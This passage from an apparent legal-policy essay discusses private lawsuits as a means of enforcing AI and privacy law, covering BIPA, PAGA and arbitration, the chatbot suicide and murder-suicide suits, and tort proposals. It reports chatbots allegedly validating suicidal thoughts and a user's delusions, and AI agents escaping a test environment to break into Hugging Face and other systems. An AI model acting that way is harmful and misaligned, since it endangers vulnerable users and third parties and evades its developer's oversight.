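Texas and Washington passed similar laws but left enforcement to their attorneys general. The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said Illinois's was the only one of the three that allowed private suits. (Since 2024 a Washington health data law has let consumers sue over some biometric data.) Texas's law was in force by 2009, but the state didn't bring its first case under it until February 2022, when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. By then private plaintiffs had been suing over the same feature in Illinois for almost seven years, and Facebook had shut it down.

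When Texas did act, Meta paid $1.4 billion, or about $48 per resident. The private case in Illinois had settled much earlier for a similar amount, about $51 per resident. None of the Texas money had to go to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned. Texas also left its small employers largely alone, while hundreds in Illinois faced suits.

A rarely used state power can still influence a large company. In 2018 Google withheld an app feature that matched selfies to famous portraits from users in both Illinois and Texas. Small businesses probably paid less attention to the Texas law. Nobody appears to have tested this properly by comparing the consent forms of similar employers in the two states.

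### PAGA: a share of the state's penalties

Under California's PAGA, the fixed sum is a penalty owed to the state. A worker notifies the state labor agency and the employer of Labor Code violations, such as missed meal breaks or unpaid overtime. If the agency does not take over the case, the worker can sue for the penalties on behalf of everyone affected. The penalty usually starts at $100 per worker for each pay period.

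For an employer with 200 workers who miss their breaks in every two-week pay period for a year, that comes to $520,000. Mondaq's *A New Day in the Life of a PAGA Action* reports that the state kept 75% of such a penalty and the workers 25% before a reform in June 2024. The split is now 65% and 35%, so the state would receive $338,000 and the workers $182,000, or $910 each. The worker who files the case has the same claim to a share as the others, unlike the relator in a False Claims Act suit. The main motive for suing is the legal fees, which a losing employer has to pay.

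The reform gave employers ways to pay less. Seyfarth (2025), a firm that defends employers, explains that an employer that takes all reasonable steps to comply within 60 days of a notice can have the penalty capped at 30% of the full amount. In the example, that would cut it to $156,000. Reasonable steps include payroll audits, written policies and training for supervisors. Workers can now generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves. Employers with fewer than 100 workers can also ask the state agency to approve a remedy before any lawsuit.

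The number of PAGA notices changed little after the reform. *The 2025 to 2026 PAGA Trend Update* (2026), by the consultancy Ankura, counts 9,437 in the year before the reform, 8,971 in the next and 8,762 in the year after that. The first figure includes notices rushed in under the old rules. A sample of settlements from before and after the reform showed no change in value. Duane Morris, which counts by calendar year, reports a rise from 9,464 notices in 2024 to almost 9,900 in 2025 (Maatman and Riley, in *VIDEO*).

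Illinois's amendment to BIPA cut the largest possible claims from billions of dollars to millions. California's PAGA reform reduced penalties for employers who corrected their violations, but it also raised workers' share of them and kept the recovery of legal fees, so a typical notice was still worth sending.

Employers may nevertheless behave better. The California Restaurant Association's *PAGA Reform 2024* (2025) cites a report by four employment law firms that businesses now audit their payrolls and train managers more often. Ankura describes the firms as employers' lawyers, and they have an interest in praising a reform their clients wanted. But the claim is plausible, since an audit can now cut an employer's penalty by 70%.

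The low requirement for filing a notice also attracts lawyers who file in bulk. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) reports that five law firms sent 24% of the 8,846 notices in the year to June 2025, often using templates with few facts about the worker. One firm sent 222 notices and reported five lawsuits. The agency infers that some lawyers use notices to get a quick payment for one worker and a fee for themselves, which would leave the state and the other workers with nothing. Moon Law Group (2026) objected that a client or lawyer may drop a case for many reasons, and that the agency had no data on why. Better evidence is that lawyers never corrected 44 of the 178 notices the agency sent back for correction.

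The agency has proposed the first regulations in PAGA's history. They include a standard form that requires more detail, and special rules for anyone who files 200 or more notices a year. Foley & Lardner's *California Proposes Regulations for Private Attorneys General Act of 2004* (2026) notes that the rules would also involve the agency more closely in settlements.

### The injury barrier

*TransUnion* (2021), the credit bureau case from the first section, is the main obstacle to fixed sums in federal court. Of the 8,185 people in the class, only the 1,853 whose files had reached businesses could claim damages for the false terrorist alerts. The majority compared the rest to a woman who drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely, and so has nothing to sue over even though she was at risk.

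Federal judges disagree about what counts as harm when a company misuses data. In 2025, two judges in California ruled on similar complaints about website trackers seven weeks apart. One found that visitors to Adidas's site had lost control of their personal information and could sue, while the other found that a visitor to Converse's site had suffered no concrete injury.

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the federal rule by staying in a state court with a looser one. Defendants often move large class actions to federal court, as one did in *Cothron*. But if the plaintiffs allege no injury, the federal judge has no power to hear the case and must send it back. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI biometric data privacy suit sent back to state court* describes Illinois residents who alleged a violation of BIPA but no injury so that their case would be heard in state court. An appeals court accepted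 the tactic.

### The arbitration barrier

The second barrier is that many companies' contracts require customers or workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually and to give up class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California's courts had treated these waivers as unfair, but the justices held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Big Questions for BIPA Case Law in 2021* (2021), federal judges in Illinois sent three BIPA cases to arbitration in 2020 and 2021, including both workplace and consumer claims.

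With a class waiver, each of the 100,000 people in the example at the start of this section has to bring their $1,000 claim alone. A lawyer who takes a quarter of one claim gets $250, which will not pay for a hearing. Some law firms respond by filing thousands of individual arbitrations together. The company often has to pay a fee for each one, so the fees alone can force it to settle. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant roughly $9.5 million in fees.

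PAGA offers a way around the waiver because the penalties belong to the state, which never signed the worker's contract. Filings have risen and fallen with court rulings on arbitration. In 2014 the California Supreme Court held that an arbitration agreement could not take away the right to bring a PAGA case, and the *Private Attorneys General Act Review* (2025) shows notices rising from 1,606 in 2013 to 4,530. In 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court let employers send a worker's own share of the case to arbitration, and notices fell by 11%. In 2023 the California court ruled that the same worker could still pursue the colleagues' share in court, and notices rose by 34%. Other things changed in those years, but the pattern suggests that arbitration clauses strongly affect how many notices are filed.

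An AI developer could protect itself in the same way by putting a class waiver in its terms of service, and an ordinary fixed-sum law would then do little for its users. A law that let users sue for the state's penalties would be harder to avoid. The waiver also would not bind people who never agreed to the terms, such as someone whose records an AI agent copies from another company. The people whose photographs Clearview collected had never agreed to its terms either.

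### The case against private suits in AI law

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) argue that states should let only government lawyers enforce AI laws. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies and filed a brief supporting the business side in *Rosenbach*.

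Goldberg and Hansen mainly complain that private lawyers look for widespread technical violations. California's consumer law once let lawyers sue nail salons for using one polish bottle on several customers, and car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate". Voters ended this in 2004 by limiting such suits to people who had lost money or property. They see BIPA as the worst current example, citing Harger's finding that the average plaintiff received $506 and the lawyers $11.5 million.

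That comparison is between one person's payment and a whole legal team's fees. If the lawyers took a third of the money, $11.5 million in fees would leave $23 million for the class, enough to pay about 45,000 people $506 each. The fees are still large, but the class would receive twice as much as its lawyers.

Goldberg and Hansen make a stronger argument about fault. When an AI system wrongly turns down an insurance customer, the developer, the insurer or the employee using the system may be at fault. A state investigator can find out which, and can let a company that acted in good faith correct the problem. California's attorney general said in 2021 that 75% of the companies that received notices under the state's privacy law had come into compliance. A private lawyer has little reason to offer the same leniency. Goldberg and Hansen also warn that a class settlement could pay a token sum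 to someone with a serious injury and end that person's right to sue for more.

People who favor private suits reply that the alternative may be no enforcement. The Illinois Supreme Court noted in *Rosenbach* that BIPA had no other enforcement mechanism, and that liability without injury gives companies the "strongest possible incentive" to prevent harm. The court also thought compliance was cheap, since a company needs only to give notice and get a signature.

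The Texas record supports the reply. Texas could have sued from 2009 but waited until 2022, and the 75% figure from California covers only companies that the attorney general had noticed. But the argument about fault is right for duties that call for judgment, because the threat of a $100 million claim will extract money from careful companies as well as careless ones. The argument is much weaker when the breach is a missing form or a false statement, because a court can check for those without deciding whether anyone was careless.

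### AI duties that touch many users

A fixed sum per person works when a breach affects many identifiable people in the same way. A law might impose duties of this kind on chatbot companies, such as telling every user that they are talking to a machine or getting a parent's consent before a child opens an account. Plaintiffs could identify the affected users from account records, and nobody would need to prove a loss. California's chatbot law, SB 243, already sets damages of $1,000 per violation for users injured by a breach.

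The truthfulness duty could work similarly if the false statement went to users. Suppose a developer told 2 million subscribers that its model had passed a child safety test, when the developer had never run the test. At $100 each, the claim would be $200 million. The care duty is a poor fit, because whether a company took reasonable precautions for one user may depend on that user's age, messages and state of mind.

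If each person affected could claim a fixed sum, the total for breaching the publication duty would be far too large. If a developer with 50 million subscribers owed each of them $1,000 for a missing transparency report, it would owe $50 billion. Judges would look for ways to avoid awarding that much, as they did in Illinois, and legislators would come under pressure to repeal the provision. Congress dealt with a similar problem in consumer lending by capping class awards for some disclosure failures at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, but a penalty per missing report would be simpler.

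A plaintiff can also count employees. SB 53 put its whistleblower protections in the Labor Code, which PAGA enforces, so a safety researcher might be able to sue under PAGA over a contract that illegally forbids reports to the authorities. No court appears to have decided this, but in 2023 Google paid $27 million to settle a PAGA case over its confidentiality rules. For 100 safety staff over a year, the basic penalty would be only $260,000, but a losing company would also pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

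If a developer protects a model's weights badly, or skips a test on a model that only its own staff use, no particular person is affected until something goes wrong, so there is no count of affected people to multiply by $1,000. A law could instead set a penalty for each day of violation, as the Clean Water Act does. At that act's maximum of more than $60,000 a day, a 90-day lapse could cost the developer over $5.4 million, enough to interest a lawyer if private plaintiffs could keep a share. The lawyer would still need someone inside the company to reveal the lapse.

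## Injured users: the chatbot death lawsuits

People with serious injuries can sue under tort law for what they have lost, without a legislature setting the value of their claim in advance. Since 2024, families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have used tort law to bring the first large group of private lawsuits over AI safety. In effect, they are enforcing the care duty, which SB 53 leaves out.

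### The first two families

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them. According to Dawn, she alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

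In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment would protect. However, she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center, so it could have raised a First Amendment defense again later in the case.

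Law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, that the line between the app and its ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This is a serious problem for a claim that a chatbot was too affectionate, but less so for a claim about a missing age check, which a court can examine without reading any conversations. Goldman also thought the First Amendment ruled out mandatory age checks online, but a month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

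In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. They did not disclose the terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods, and that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

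### Thirty-three cases in San Francisco

Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. In February 2026 a California court put twelve cases under one judge, who can settle the questions they share, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The lawyers' motion described eight of the cases in detail. Five of those concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

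By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. *Raine* is one of them and does not appear to have reached trial. One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into conversations about ancient philosophy that romanticized death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit that represents the father, filed two other suits that week for adults who survived what it calls AI-induced psychosis.

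The claims now extend beyond mental health. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule on which she reduced her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

### The murder-suicide

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker with a history of mental illness, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours, and it had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

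The two estates sued separately that December. The executor of Adams's estate, a bank, sued in state court, and that case is now part of the San Francisco group. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, and the first over a homicide. The bank alleges that Sam Altman personally overrode safety objections, and that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short. Nobody could have sued over that breach in 2024, but it became part of a lawsuit after someone died.

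The law firm Hagens Berman filed the second suit in federal court on December 29 on behalf of Soelberg's estate. The firm's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* lists the alleged design defects, which include accepting a user's false premises, failing to recognize signs of psychosis, and continuing a conversation that put an identified person in danger.

OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause this case because it overlapped with the bank's. He refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence toward Adams is a different question from whether it encouraged her son's suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame for either death. The case continues before another judge, William Orrick.

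### Product or service?

Most of the families make two main claims, negligence and strict product liability. To establish negligence, they have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires them to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, however careful the company was. California makes this second claim easier still, because once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

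OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply to it. Courts have disagreed about the same question for social media. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's argument yet, and his ruling will affect what all 33 cases are worth. If he agrees with OpenAI, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove what a careful developer would have done differently.

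AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Why lawyers take these cases

Personal injury lawyers, including those at Hagens Berman, usually work on contingency. If a death case would settle for $10 million, and the lawyers would keep 40% and spend $1.5 million preparing it for trial, they would break even with a 37.5% chance of success. If dozens of similar cases share expert witnesses and internal documents, the cost might fall to $500,000 each and the break-even chance to 12.5%. The real settlement figures are secret, so these numbers only illustrate the incentive.

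The evidence is also unusually good, because a family may find the whole conversation saved in the victim's account. Adams's estate was in a weaker position because the account belonged to her son. Its complaint relied on conversations he had posted on social media.

The defendants can pay damages. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, after a rise. The plaintiffs' lawyers also had experience suing technology companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia and now represents the Habibs, opened in 2021 to bring injury suits against social media companies. Edelson, which represents Adams's estate, had helped win the $650 million settlement with Facebook over face scans in Illinois. Arbitration clauses are less of an obstacle than in consumer cases, since a child can often cancel a contract and Adams never agreed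 to OpenAI's terms.

The same incentives discourage lawsuits over less severe harms. Florida's attorney general complains that ChatGPT weakens its users' critical thinking. That may be true of millions of people, but none of them has lost enough for a lawyer to take the case.

### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their chatbots soon after families sued.

| Date | Legal pressure | Change |
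|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| September 2025 | The Raines sued in August | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| November 2025 | More suits, a federal inquiry and a new California law | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats |
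| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages in order to apply teenage safeguards |
| February 2026 | Court coordinates the first twelve OpenAI cases | OpenAI retires GPT-4o, the model named in many of the suits |

The timing suggests the suits mattered, but they were not the only pressure. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still chose it. The October 2024 pop-up is the clearest case of a suit having an effect, since it appeared within about a day of Garcia's suit and before regulators had shown much interest.

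The companies made these changes in response to the prospect of further suits and bad publicity, though no court had ordered them and no jury had found either company liable. Shavell's theory predicts this response when defendants take the threat seriously. But most of the changes protect minors. Three of the five people who died in the cases described in the lawyers' motion were adults, and neither parental controls nor age checks would have helped them.

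### California's SB 243 and the state suits

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning ones that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services, and must publish the details. If the chatbot could pass for human, they must disclose that it is AI. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

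Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. In a death case the $1,000 is irrelevant, but the family benefits from having a definite duty to point to. Proving that an operator had no suicide protocol is much easier than proving that it was careless, so p rises. Someone who notices that the protocol is missing from the company's website but has not been injured can't sue. Defendants may also dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion.

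States began suing later. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026, more than a year and a half after Garcia. Its complaint opens with OpenAI's page about parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." The attorney general alleges deceptive business practices and a public nuisance, and estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. The state has to show that OpenAI misled the public about safety, not that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so the suit enforces a duty to be truthful under an ordinary consumer law.

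Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is also that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Private plaintiffs sued over chatbots before the states did, whereas under the Clean Water Act citizens mostly add to enforcement where the government is already active.

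### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon answer, in Europe, the question that Schulman faces. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm or damage to personal property. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

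It also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the judge presumes that the product was defective. The judge must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. When a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

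A European family suing over a chatbot released in 2027 may therefore have an easier case than the Raines. But the family would probably win less, because European courts award smaller sums for a death and few European countries allow punitive damages. Only individuals can claim, so if an AI agent destroyed a company's systems, the company would have to sue under another law.

### Proving a missed precaution

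Each chatbot suit concerns harm to one or two people. Injury law is harder to apply to the disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent.

A jury can easily imagine what OpenAI might have done for Adam Raine, such as ending the conversation or alerting his parents. But if a model escaped its developer's control and damaged a power grid, a plaintiff suing for negligence would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the damage. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that a model stays under control, so a developer could argue that it did everything anyone knew how to do.

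Voluntary standards can fill part of this gap. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tugs had radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could follow common industry practice and still be negligent if a cheap, effective test existed and nobody used it.

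A developer's own promises can also be evidence. Courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its internal safety policy, though the breach alone does not prove negligence. Someone injured by a model could therefore cite the developer's SB 53 framework, even though they cannot enforce it directly. A drawback is that using frameworks as evidence gives developers one more reason to keep them vague. Four of the eight ChatGPT cases described in the motion also rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of carelessness. A plaintiff might make the same argument using SB 53 after a catastrophe.

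### Tracing the harm to one model

Adam Raine's chat history showed which company's model he had used. But a criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers might have used three companies' models, including an open-weight model run on the criminal's own machine with no outside record. Each developer could blame the criminal or the other developers.

The California Supreme Court relaxed the rules for a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman had cancer that she attributed to a drug her mother took during pregnancy, but she could not find out who had made the pills. The court let her sue several manufacturers and divided liability by market share. That was fair because the pills were identical, but AI models differ, and one may have refused the request that another carried out.

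The lawsuit by Adams's estate is the closest existing test of liability to outsiders, since she was the victim of someone else's use of ChatGPT. In a related case, a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, and in April 2026 a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended for the time being (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). In both cases the plaintiffs knew who had used a chatbot and which chatbot it was.

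### Harm too large to pay for

Even a plaintiff who could prove everything could not collect more than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this limit, which gives a company little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay.

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and courts could collect at most $100 billion from the developer. That may be an overestimate even for a company worth $850 billion, because most of its value is expected future profit, which a disaster would wipe out. The table shows the precaution's value to the public and the most that a developer interested only in money would spend on it under each rule.

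| Damage from the disaster | Value to the public | Most it would spend under strict liability | Most it would spend under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer pays after a disaster whether or not it took the precaution. The precaution lowers its chance of losing $100 billion from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth $500 million to the company. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing, so the precaution removes the whole 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which is worth $1 billion. Negligence therefore gives a company that could not pay for a disaster a stronger reason to be careful. This assumes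 that a court can tell which precautions were reasonable, and that it would hold the developer liable for the whole disaster if it skipped one.

A $3 billion precaution against a trillion-dollar disaster would be well worth the money for the public, but the developer would not take it under either rule. The threat of lawsuits would be too weak to prevent the harm, even though there would be plenty of plaintiffs and lawyers would sue afterward for a share of $100 billion.

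### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this limit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*. He would make developers strictly liable for the harm their advanced models cause, because he considers training and releasing such models abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. He would also let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident was a near miss for a much larger one.

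Suppose releasing a certain model carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs someone $1 million and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the developer could pay only $100 billion, the other $900 billion would go unpaid, which averages out to $90 million per release. To make the developer bear that amount, courts would have to collect it when the smaller accident happened. Since that would happen in only one release out of ten, the punitive award would have to be $900 million.

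The proposal would greatly change who sues. A $1 million accident that caused no physical injuries might not be worth a long fight against a frontier developer. With $900 million at stake, a lawyer taking a one-third share could earn $300 million, and every near miss with an identifiable victim would attract offers from lawyers to take the case.

Existing law would not allow it. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and an honest accident involves none of these. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 900 times the loss. Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award of 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme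 could have caused much greater harm.

The calculation also requires estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert says 0.001% and another says 0.1%, the award is either $90 million or $9 billion. Juries would have little basis for choosing between them.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence should remain the main rule. The chief objection to strict liability is that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If a free chatbot gives a million people useful medical advice and one person a fatal answer, strict liability makes the developer pay for the death, though it earns almost nothing from the useful advice. The developer might then make the chatbot refuse all medical questions, leaving people worse off. A court applying negligence can weigh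 those benefits when it decides what reasonable care requires. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), makes a similar point about AI's unseen benefits.

Ramakrishnan also finds product liability too narrow for frontier AI. It fits poorly when someone steals a model's weights, or when a model causes harm while only the developer's own staff are using it. Negligence covers both cases because it concerns the company's conduct and does not depend on a sale.

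Weil replies that negligence is the wrong test when no known precaution is good enough. Courts applying it ask whether the developer took care while building the model, and rarely whether it should have built the model at all. A developer that followed every accepted practice and still caused a disaster would owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to count the remaining risk as a cost, and might wait until safety research had found adequate precautions.

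Ramakrishnan would close part of this gap with a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from product liability. If a model did something closely resembling a serious crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer had done wrong. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computers, for example, the victim would not have to search the developer's files for the precaution it missed. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful and was not liable. Ramakrishnan would also let people recover for some economic and emotional harm that negligence law now often excludes.

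The last problem Ramakrishnan raises, which no version of liability solves, is that a developer that finds a new danger has created evidence for future plaintiffs, while one that never looked has nothing to hand over. The lawsuits against OpenAI already rely on warnings from its own staff. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts must be able to check that developers are investigating the risks. A legislature could also bar plaintiffs from using safety research in court, but families like the Raines would then lose some of their best evidence.

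## After the Hugging Face break-in: who sued and who did not

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and exposed confidential information. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

The attack does not appear to have injured anyone, so the lawyers who bring chatbot death cases had no client here. The table lists who might have sued and what each had done by early December 2026.

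| Possible plaintiff | Action so far | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Public demands, no known suit | Damages, an injunction, legal fees |
| Other organizations whose systems the agents entered | No known suit | The same |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Sued OpenAI on September 29 | An injunction, legal fees |
| Four other nonprofits | Sued five AI companies on November 12 | An injunction, legal fees |
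| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI on November 16 | Civil penalties, profits from the violations, an injunction, an order to remove the danger |

### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face has the clearest claim. California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, covers anyone who knowingly enters a computer system without permission or causes someone else to. The system's owner can sue for its losses, including the cost of finding out what the intruder changed, and the court can award legal fees. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using as a defense the argument that the agents acted on their own.

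Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, chose to bargain in public instead. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026), he asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents had done for researchers to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for developers who use Hugging Face to build defenses. By July 27 OpenAI had agreed to neither. PCWPlus' *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítés szeretne*, a Hungarian report from August 1 that cites CNN, reports that Hugging Face is not going to court for now. No suit or settlement appears to have become public since.

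The likely damages are one reason for Hugging Face not to sue. Suppose the attack cost it $3 million in staff time, repairs and outside help, and that a suit would cost $5 million. With an 80% chance of recovering both amounts, Hugging Face would gain $1.4 million on average, after years of work. It would gain more if public pressure secured even 5% of the computing power it had asked for. A court would also be unlikely to order OpenAI to publish the agents' records. Hugging Face could get them as evidence, but probably under an order to keep them confidential.

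Hugging Face also has business reasons to avoid a fight with OpenAI. It distributes the models that OpenAI releases for anyone to download, and the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both companies. The publicity alone was useful to Hugging Face. The day after Delangue made his demands, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for cyber defense. Hugging Face was a founding member, and OpenAI was not included. The Next Web notes that Delangue had in effect already made the case for the alliance.

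A lawsuit would also open Hugging Face's own security to scrutiny. OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face was partly to blame for the break-in and could demand internal documents to support that argument. Customers whose data leaked could later use the same documents against Hugging Face. A larger damages claim against OpenAI would also make Hugging Face seem to owe those customers more.

Hugging Face can still sue. The California law gives it three years from discovering the damage, and a similar federal law gives it two. Waiting has little downside, because the attorney general's case may bring out evidence that Hugging Face could use without paying to find it.

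### The other victims

OpenAI's agents had entered other systems too. California's list of them includes the software package distributor RubyGems, the German website DseWiki, Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents got into their systems.

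Each of them could probably sue under the same anti-hacking law, but most could recover less than Hugging Face and would face the same legal bills. Foreign governments can also sue in American courts. British Columbia, for example, has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a school shooting (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). But a government can also put pressure on OpenAI through its own regulators, which is cheaper.

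Individuals are in the weakest position. The state alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. California's privacy law lets victims of data theft collect fixed damages, originally $100 to $750 each, but from the business that failed to protect the data, not from the thief. The law also covers only certain data, such as Social Security numbers and medical details, so a name with a birth date and address is not enough. Employees would therefore need to prove an actual loss from OpenAI's conduct. In federal court, under *TransUnion*, they would also have trouble if the agents saw their records but did not pass them to anyone. No such suit appears to exist.

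### The attorney general's case

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued its nonprofit foundation and its operating company two months later. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. The attorney general's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

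In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as "science fiction fantasies." Delangue, by contrast, had called the attack unprecedented, the first by autonomous agents. Bonta's theory is better for a plaintiff, because it is hard to call OpenAI careless if nobody could have expected the attack. Setting up a test badly is an ordinary mistake of a type that courts know how to judge.

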